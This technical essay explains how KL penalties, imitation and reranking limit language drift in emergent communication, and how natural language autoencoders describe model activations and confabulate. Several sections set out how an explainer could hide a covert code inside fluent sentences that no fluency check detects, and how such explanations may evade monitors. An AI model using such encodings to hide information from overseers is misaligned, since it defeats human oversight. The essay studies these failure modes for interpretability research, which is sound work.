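Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that the KL penalty amounts to a language-model reward for fluency plus a reward for varied output. Without the reward for variety, a heavily weighted fluency reward pushes the explainer towards a few stock sentences.

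Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty prevents. An explainer that maximises reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring messages, however odd they are. With the penalty, the best possible explainer is instead

$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(m)\, e^{r(m)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*m*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

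$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is a constant, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

Suppose the reference model, given a negative film review, writes "The plot drags" with probability 0.010 and "The music is slow" with probability 0.001. The reviewer liked the music, but the listener has begun to treat "music" as a sign of a negative review. The listener gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 after the honest message about the plot and 0.99 after the coded message about the music. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 0.1, the best explainer is still more likely to write the honest message, by 3.9 to 1 instead of the reference model's 10 to 1. If β is 0.01, the coded message becomes about 1,400 times as probable as the honest one.

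The penalty works against the code here because the reference model is conditioned on the review, so it assigns a low probability to a complaint about the music. A language model that isn't conditioned on the review might assign equal probability to "The acting is good" and "The acting is bad". An explainer could then swap the two without changing its fluency score, and the permutation argument from the first section would apply again.

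### How much a fluent message can carry

The KL penalty also limits how much a message can reveal about anything the reference doesn't receive. Let *V* be that content, such as the target model's decision, and let *M* be the message. Then

$$I(V; M) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_V\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(M \mid V) \,\|\, \pi_0(M)\big)\big],$$

where *I* is the information that the message gives about the content. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a short proof: the right-hand side exceeds the left by the divergence between the explainer's overall output and the reference's, which can't be negative. The same bound holds if both models have read the review and only the explainer receives the decision. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes that researchers often use this bound deliberately,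 to limit what a learned representation can carry.

Take an explanation of 150 tokens with an average divergence of 0.05 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At that level, the explainer gives its chosen tokens only about 5% more probability than the reference does, on a geometric average. The total is

$$150 \times 0.05 = 7.5 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{7.5} \approx 1{,}800,$$

so the message could identify one of about 1,800 equally likely alternatives. By Fano's inequality, which relates information to error rates, a listener allowed to be wrong a tenth of the time could distinguish at most about 9,000.

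An explainer could use the whole budget without writing an odd sentence. It could divide everything the reference might write into 1,800 groups of equal total probability, assign one group to each alternative, and draw each message from the matching group. The reference could have written any of these messages. If the alternatives are equally common, the explainer's messages as a whole have exactly the same distribution as the reference's, so no fluency score could distinguish them. Training may never produce such a scheme, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

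Encoding a film-review label takes far less, only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If the reference starts half its explanations with "The" and half with "This", the explainer could use "The" for negative and "This" for positive. Spread over 150 tokens, the 0.69 nats come to less than 0.005 nats per token.

Raising β doesn't help to separate honest messages from coded ones, because it penalises both for diverging from the reference. It can even favour the code when the target model behaves unexpectedly. Suppose the classifier labels a glowing review negative. A reference given only the review might report a negative label 1% of the time, so an honest message diverges from it by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. The "The" and "This" code still diverges by only 0.69 nats. Giving the reference the decision too would remove the penalty on honest messages, but the bound would then no longer limit what the message reveals about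 the decision. The reference would also already have to be able to describe such decisions honestly.

A per-token penalty can also affect which part of a message changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies models that reason before answering and are rewarded only for the final answer. It argues that the penalty favours changing the few answer tokens rather than the reasoning, because each changed token adds to the penalty. In an explanation, if the reference would choose "music" 1% of the time, replacing "plot" with "music" adds about 4.6 nats, or 0.03 per token over 150 tokens.

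The usual penalty also doesn't require the explainer to keep using every honest sentence the reference can produce. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the penalty applies to text that is unlikely under the reference, but not to the loss of valid alternatives. A model can therefore settle on a narrow set of shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already produces them.

### A translation game with English in the middle

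Most explanations have no single correct wording, so drift in their meaning is hard to measure. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) avoids this problem with a translation game. One network, the explainer, translates a French sentence into English, and another, the listener, translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the probability the listener assigns to the correct German sentence, but the researchers also had a human English translation of every sentence and used it to check the explainer's English.

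Both networks first learned ordinary translation from transcripts of TED talks. They then trained together on 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. The researchers capped the English message at the length of the French sentence because the explainer tended to repeat the same token indefinitely.

They tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was the probability of the message under an English language model. The second, called grounding, used a separate model that had learned to match captions with photographs. The explainer got a higher reward if this model could match its message to the photograph that the French caption described. Because the matching model had been trained in advance on human captions, it worked much like the frozen listeners in the previous section, while the main listener kept learning.

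The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100. BLEU counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation, and penalises output that is too short. Here, English BLEU measures drift and German BLEU measures success at the task.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Explainer frozen, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
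| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and language model (WikiText) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task, language model (WikiText) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task and language model (photo captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task, language model (photo captions) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Direct French to German, no English | – | 30.73 |

WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the photo captions in these rows come from the MS COCO dataset. With the task reward alone, the German score improved by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. One English message read "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by several more repetitions of "table". The listener still produced the German for an old man looking at the table. In another run, the explainer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in the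 training data linked the two words.

The language-model reward recovered most of the lost English, but much of the recovery was in grammar. When the human translation contained the infinitive marker "to", the explainer trained on the task alone produced it 22% of the time, and adding the language-model reward raised this to 55%. The figure rose only from 38% to 39% for nouns and from 17% to 18% for verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Grounding then raised it to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

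Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented example in which the explainer has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, it might send "floopy globber". With a reward for good English, it might send "democracy is a political system", which is fluent but could serve equally well as a code. With grounding too, it might send "a pair of elephants and a large feline". A reader would notice something wrong with "floopy globber" but might believe the sentence about democracy. Rewarding fluency alone therefore removes the visible signs of drift without necessarily removing the drift. In the experiment, the explainer trained without grounding had slightly better fluency scores than the grounded one, but its messages were further from the human translations.

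BLEU is also an unreliable measure of meaning. A correct paraphrase, "A pair of elephants and a large feline", shares only two words with the intended message, while the incorrect "2 elephants and 0 lion" shares four out of five. The gain from grounding is fairly small, between 1.1 and 2.0 points of English BLEU depending on the language model, and scores varied by up to 1.9 points between runs. Lee and colleagues found the differences statistically significant, but they compared sentences from one typical run of each kind. The more convincing evidence is that grounding improved English with all four language models they tried, and that they didn't see "punk" or similar substitutions in the grounded explainer.

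The constraints also improved the task score. In theory, a constraint can't raise the highest reward available in training, so the unconstrained pair must have missed better solutions or learned ones that worked less well on new sentences. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints kept the pair within a more stable set of possible languages. Freezing the explainer preserved its English completely, but the German score rose only to 22.37 because the explainer couldn't adapt from talks to captions.

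### Human examples before and during the game

A pair of models can also keep training on human language while learning the task. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues call this supervised self-play in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020). Some updates train the models to imitate human examples, and others reward them for succeeding together.

Training by imitation and then self-play worked better than the reverse order in two games. In one, a speaker describes an object with six properties and a listener reconstructs it. In the other, a speaker describes a photograph and a listener picks it out from ten. Some earlier work had used the opposite order, with agents first inventing a language that researchers hoped to translate into a natural one later.

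A small version of the object game, with ten values and ten words, shows why the order of imitation and self-play matters. If the models first learn the correct words for some of the values, self-play assigns the remaining words to the remaining values. If they invent a code first, imitation corrects only the words in the examples. Suppose the invented code uses "blue" for red and "red" for green. Teaching the models to call red things "red" then leaves one word for both colors, so the listener can't tell them apart. Even when Lowe and colleagues started the models with artificial languages that had exactly the right structure, the models needed three times as many human examples as when they started with imitation.

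In the photograph game, alternating between imitation and self-play worked better than switching once from imitation to self-play. Performance with a speaker of the target language usually fell after a round of self-play, then rose above its previous level after the next round of imitation. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. However, these tests measured how well a trained listener understood human descriptions, so they are weaker evidence that people would understand a trained speaker, which is what matters for explanations.

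Lu and colleagues tested supervised self-play on the speaker's side by repeating the translation game. The weight in the table is the importance of imitation relative to the task. Fluency is the average negative log probability of the English under a language model, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a separate model picked the right photograph from 20 using the English message.

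| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Fluency (lower is better) | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
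| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Human examples pair an input with a description of that input, so imitating them teaches meaning as well as style. With a weight of 1, supervised self-play kept the English intact and slightly improved the match with the photographs, without making the German worse. A weight of 5 made the English a little better but the German clearly worse.

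These figures come from the point in training when each method's German was best, so they don't show a problem that appeared later. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the English from supervised self-play suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Giving imitation more weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the task score. When the collapse occurred, the imitation and task objectives also began to push the explainer's parameters in opposite directions. The researchers suspect that the TED talks used for imitation were too different from the photo captions used for the task.

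### Copying a teacher before it drifts too far

Seeded iterated learning, the last method in the table, needs human examples only at the start. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Copy the current explainer, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its listener on the task for a while.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
4. Let the student's listener adapt to the new messages.

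In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps and the student imitated it for only 200. The short imitation phase comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student that trains briefly should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss its quirks. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable under a language model than its teacher's. When the cycles were stopped early and ordinary task training continued, the English soon deteriorated.

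The method did best on German and on fluency, but its messages matched the photographs no better than before joint training. The fluency score was also a poor measure of whether a message made sense. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the explainer wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Brief imitation filters out irregular usage, but it can miss a private meaning that is used consistently. If a teacher always used "punk" for "child", a student would probably learn that as easily as the correct word.

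Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English messages. People who saw the French original preferred seeded iterated learning to the untrained explainer 60% of the time, while people who saw only the English tended to prefer the untrained explainer. These differences weren't statistically significant. If they are real, they suggest that the training improved meaning but made the style somewhat worse, the reverse of what a language-model reward does. People who saw the French preferred the human translation to the output of seeded iterated learning 77% of the time.

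The follow-up found that an explainer trained this way became worse at predicting human translations. Adding imitation of human examples to the teacher's training reduced this problem and avoided the late collapse of supervised self-play. It also gave the highest English BLEU of the methods compared.

Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, using a language model trained on captions as the reference. It did worse than no penalty on both languages, which they attribute mainly to the penalty's reward for varied output. With that reward removed, the penalty did better than training on the task alone, but the language still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. The reference model had no access to the French sentence, so the penalty could measure only whether a message resembled a caption.

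### Choosing among sentences instead of rewriting them

Lazaridou and colleagues used human listeners to compare several of these methods in the game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes. Every speaker below started as an image-captioning model, and people gave 400 answers for each. All figures are for the difficult image pairs.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
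| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captioning together, low weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and captioning together, high weight on captions | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking | 83% | 86% |

The KL penalty restored nearly all the lost fluency, raising the messages' log probability from −442 to about −12. But people's accuracy rose by only 7 points and remained 9 points below their accuracy with the untrained model. Putting more weight on captions also made the messages more fluent, but no easier for people to understand.

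In reranking, a frozen captioning model writes 20 candidate captions for the target scene, and a second component learns from the listener's reward to choose one. The version in the table estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after reading each caption, and combines that with how probable the caption is. Among the speakers using machine-written captions, it was the only one that did significantly better with human listeners than the captioning model alone.

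Part of the reranker's advantage comes from being able to compare both scenes, while the speakers trained with reward alone or with a KL penalty received only the target scene. Freezing the sentence writer also doesn't guarantee shared meaning, as the "Mike has a hat" example showed. Choosing one of 20 samples limits the divergence from the captioning model to ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats for the whole message, whatever its length, but this is still more than the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats needed to pick one of two scenes.

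Replacing the jointly trained listener with a fixed one helped the weaker method more. People's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty and from 86% to 87% for the reranker.

Reranking can only choose from the outputs the frozen model already produces. A captioning model has learned to describe scenes, so some of its 20 captions are likely to be useful. A language model that has never learned to describe another model's internal states may produce 20 wrong candidates, and reranking would then select a wrong one.

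### What current training keeps

The KL penalty and the practice of starting with supervised training are both standard for language models in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same penalised objective, with the penalty spread over the tokens and a supervised model often used as the reference. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the supervised model supplies fluency, instruction-following and a sense of what a reasonable response looks like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply the same penalty to natural language autoencoders, which the next section covers.

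Researchers also still select outputs during generation. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering a model's samples as another way to approximate the distribution that KL-penalised training aims for. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a redesigned reward to steer a model's output as it writes, without retraining the model. GPT-4 judged the steered responses better than or equal to those of other methods in 66% of comparisons.

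Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty when they train models to reason. *APO* (2025) found that models that handle both text and images improved faster at first without the penalty, but their reasoning later declined as they forgot earlier knowledge. They also scored lower on general benchmarks than models trained with it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty and suggests that the case for removing it applies mainly to models with no supervised fine-tuning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), constraining the size of the gradients instead worked better than either keeping or dropping the penalty.

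The listener's success is only a proxy for a person's understanding, and training the explainer with a KL penalty may not bring the two closer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the reference, a KL penalty increased the proxy reward used in training but not the true reward. Stopping training early worked just as well for the true reward.

The newer practice of replacing the reference during training could weaken the penalty further. In long runs, the penalty can come to dominate the loss and stop the model from improving, so *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same to keep each change gradual. This makes sense for a model judged on correct answers, but each reset would let an explainer move further from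 the original reference. Once it had begun to write "music" for "plot", the next reference would do so too, and the penalty would then discourage it from going back.

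## How well do these constraints hold when language models describe activations?

The constraints keep the explanations readable but do much less to keep them true. Language models trained to describe another model's internal states still write recognisable English. On the open models tested so far, however, most of the checkable claims in these explanations have no support in the text the target model was reading, and longer training hasn't reduced the share of unsupported claims.

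### What an activation is

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a few dozen layers of calculation, and each layer adjusts it based on earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token as it leaves one layer. After a model reads "The plot drags and the jokes fall", its activation at "fall" may reflect that the text is a review, that the reviewer is unhappy and that the next word is probably "flat". But this information is spread across thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what it is by looking at them.

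An activation can also hold information that never appears in the model's output, such as an indication that the input is a test. Researchers would like to find this information, but nobody knows the correct description of an activation. They therefore can't train an explainer on correct descriptions, or check the result against a known answer, as they can when a listener has to recover a film-review classifier's label.

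### Building a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead train for reconstruction of the activation. They start with three copies of one language model. The first is the target model, which stays frozen. The second becomes the explainer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the activation multiplied by a constant. The third becomes the listener, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation as ordinary text, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The explainer and listener together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

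Write *h* for an activation, *m* for the message that the explainer *E* writes about it, and *L*(*m*) for the listener's guess. Training lowers the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim E(h)}\big[\lVert h - L(m) \rVert^2\big].$$

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

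$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the pair's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The relabelling argument from the first section also applies to this loss, and three additions are meant to keep the explainer and listener from developing a private code.

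The first is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its answers are guesses about what the target model might be representing. One passage about a Korean court broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude noted the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the dynasty's name. The explainer then learned to produce such guesses from activations, and the listener learned to produce activations from the guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

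The explainer and listener then train together. At each step, the explainer writes several messages about the same activation, and the listener reconstructs the activation from each. The explainer becomes more likely to write messages like those that led to smaller errors than the rest of the group, while the listener adjusts to reduce its errors on all of them. The second addition is a KL penalty, like the one derived in the previous section, that penalizes the explainer during this stage for diverging from its version after the warm start. The third addition limits each explanation to fewer than 500 tokens.

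### Which constraint does which job

The evidence is clearest for the warm start. A plain copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a token, so it responds to one with nonsense. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose, so the listener must have been learning to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start with preventing this. They think enough further training would probably produce a private code anyway, though they haven't seen one in their runs.

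The KL penalty slows any later drift. Because the reference model also receives the activation, it gives a low probability to messages that don't fit the activation, as well as to bad English. But it learned which messages fit from Claude's guesses, and it gets many details wrong. Replacing one invented name with another may therefore increase the penalty very little. The information bound in the previous section doesn't prevent this either, since it covers only content that the reference model does not receive.

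The 500-token cap on explanations is meant to prevent copying. If the explainer could reconstruct the whole input from the activation and write it down, the listener, which is built from the same model, could read that text and produce nearly the same activation, but a human reader would learn nothing new. The training activations come from texts longer than 500 tokens, so the explainer can't copy a whole text, although it sometimes quotes a sentence word for word. The cap does almost nothing to prevent private codes, because 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 7,800 bits.

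### What training improved

The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the explanations on five kinds of question with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one of the tests, which used a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions. A small square marked either the correct option every time or a wrong one every time, and the explanation should reveal which. Scores rose during training for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on text classification for the Opus 4.6 explanations.

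A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores show that the explanations became more informative, but not that they revealed anything hidden. Bazzani and Mossing have better evidence of that. They chose three facts that a model might use to predict text but might not report: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about each fact in 32 different phrasings, giving it either the document or an NLA's explanations of a few of Qwen's activations from that document. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations. The advantage may shrink with stronger target models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at working out these facts from the text alone.

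The writing got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, since nothing rewarded good prose. Basing the explainer's reward on the logarithm of the error may have made the decline worse. When they removed the logarithm in informal experiments, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

The explanations also contained many false claims about the text, a problem known as confabulation. One explanation of the Korean passage named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Another, about a rhyme involving a carrot and a rabbit, included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 pair, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details. The overall rate of false claims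 stayed about the same during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for their themes and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens.

Training and using the explainer and listener takes a lot of computation. Joint training on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours, to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. After training, explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million. The researchers regard that as roughly the practical limit. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text and explained the average. This worked better than explaining single activations for revealing that a model had made something up, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but worse for revealing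 a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

### A second version with looser ties to meaning

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and applied it to the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. In Chalnev's warm start, the explainer practised answering questions about activations and predicting the tokens around them, on about 50,000 examples, rather than learning from Claude's guesses. The KL penalty compared each message with what the original Qwen model would write without the activation, so it could discourage odd text but not text that didn't fit the activation.

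The resulting explanations usually had the right outline but got the details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the explanation described Sarah giving away marbles. The explanations could still be used to tell activations apart. Chalnev had the explainer describe 1,000 activations and found that, for 95.7% of them, the listener's reconstruction was closer to the original than to any of the other 999. But telling 1,000 activations apart takes only about 10 bits of information, which an explanation of up to 128 tokens can easily supply while getting most of its specifics wrong.

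Chalnev then compared the explanations with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained on labelled examples to answer one yes-or-no question. Chalnev scored the explanations by having GPT-5 read each one and answer the same question. The table gives accuracy for activations at the last token of each text.

| Question | Linear probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
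| Is the film review positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in the biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the noun singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Which language is it? (after training on multilingual text) | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The probes also won every comparison when Chalnev averaged over all the tokens in each text. The comparison favors the probes because each is trained for a single question, while the explainer has to describe the activation without knowing the question. The language result shows how much the training text matters. An explainer trained only on English gains nothing by mentioning that a text is in English, and it didn't learn to name other languages until they appeared in training.

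The results were worse for arithmetic. Chalnev gave Qwen problems such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, a probe found the first digit every time, so the activation encoded it. The explanations never gave the right answer. They contained its first digit 52% of the time, but even that may overstate their accuracy, because the explainer mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem was.

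Even a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because an explainer that recognises the sum from the activation could work out the answer itself. A reader could not tell whether the target model had already reached it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a text can be enough while describing the activation wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this pattern in one of Anthropic's released pairs. When scored with the pair's own listener, explanations fitted their activations better than explanations from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. They fitted better than versions of themselves with one false claim added in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is within the range expected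 from guessing.

### Praise of Carthage and a false start

If the warm start teaches the explainer Claude's guesses, the finished explanations might just repeat them. The false-start experiment in the first section tested this by changing only what Claude wrote. It used Anthropic's released code, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model.

They first made a harmless change, adding to each of Claude's guesses a sentence associated with the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The explainer learned to end each explanation with this sentence, but joint training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. Next they had Claude express a love of Carthage within the guesses themselves, for example through comparisons to its merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 explanations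 in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither praised it, and one referred to Carthage College.

This is probably because explanations in these experiments were capped at 150 tokens, and a remark repeated for every activation uses up tokens without helping the listener. So joint training does correct one kind of error in the warm start, namely material unrelated to the activation. A bias that varied with the activation might well survive, because the listener could use it.

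To test that possibility, the researchers in the other experiment told Claude to identify the features a model would use, and then to write nonsense that was related to them but entirely false. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the text had promised a list of exactly seven grains. It still quoted the last word, "wheat", correctly, as it nearly always did for other texts.

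To measure truth, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim against its text. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text. A claim that fails this test could still be true of the target model's internal state, though this is hard to believe for most of the invented claims.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
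|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The difference between the two pairs is hardly visible in their final FVE. The normal pair is perhaps more worrying, because it gained 0.09 in FVE during joint training while losing almost two-thirds of its plausible claims.

The researchers suggest two reasons why a pair can reconstruct activations so well from false statements. The first is that a few true parts of the explanation account for nearly all of the reconstruction. The explanations usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. The researchers also trained a pair on guesses cut down to the last paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after only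 540 steps.

The other explanation is that the false statements follow a consistent pattern. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about cooking, the listener can learn which falsehoods go with which texts. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up its teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers the teacher wrote.

If the first possibility is right, the explanation is accurate in one place and padded elsewhere, and the reader needs to know which part to trust. If the second is right, the explainer and listener have a private code made of fluent English sentences. The last-paragraph result favours the first. But joint training quickly removed Carthage because it wasted space, and one might expect it to have replaced the false paragraphs too if they were equally useless, so they probably convey at least the general subject.

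The experiments used one small, rather old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic's configuration called for. Their best pair was also far less accurate than the pair for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the Opus pair had a lower FVE (0.61). The exact percentages may therefore not carry over to larger models, but the weak link between FVE and truth probably will.

### Does better reconstruction bring more false claims?

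Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in pairs trained on Claude, while the Qwen experiment found that it rose. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained new pairs on three open models and also found a rise. As FVE increased, so did the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support, and the number of defects in the writing. An index combining the two had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that one causes the other. The difference from the Claude result could come from the target models, the judges or the amount of training.

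They also examined the four pairs that Anthropic has released. One model answered questions about the source text from the explanation alone, or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another model compared each claim in the explanation with the text.

| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
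| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The figure for Qwen is close to the 7.6% of claims that the false-start researchers found plausible, although the two groups used different judges and criteria. Larger target models did better, except that Llama did no better than the larger Gemma despite having more than twice as many parameters.

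The explanations are useful even though they are mostly unsupported. One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it supplied three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two end somewhat like "Grizzell", and the listener may be able to use that resemblance, but a person would be misinformed.

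Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward itself. When the activation *h* and the listener's guess *u* both have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. If μ(*m*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to the message *m*, the listener does best by pointing its guess in the direction of μ(*m*), and the smallest error it can expect is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(m) \rVert.$$

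The expected error depends only on the average of the activations that a message leaves possible. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The message "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west cancel out in the average, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no message, and the explainer gets no reward for this kind of true statement.

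Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the listener the message and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the message "east or west" now rules out north, and the explainer gets credit for it. On all three models, pairs trained this way kept much of the gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims increased less and the writing had fewer defects. As Lek and colleagues point out, the reward is still for predicting the activation, so unsupported wording can still increase it.

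For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare each explanation with the text, then rewarded the explainer for true claims and penalized it for false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. The main drawback was that explanations became less sensitive to concepts artificially added to the target model's activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be wrong. This method only works for claims about the text. An NLA is meant to produce claims about what the target model was planning, and nobody can check those in the same way.

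Stopping early may help too. Over 500 steps of joint training, all of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved steeply in the first 100. After that, some got worse while reconstruction kept improving. Explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the target model was solving without writing out its steps, and less informative about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may help the listener less than other details that could fill the same space.

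### Finding hidden motives with unreliable explanations

Explanations with many false details can still help an auditor if they lead to a hypothesis that other evidence can confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, then searched the training data and found such examples.

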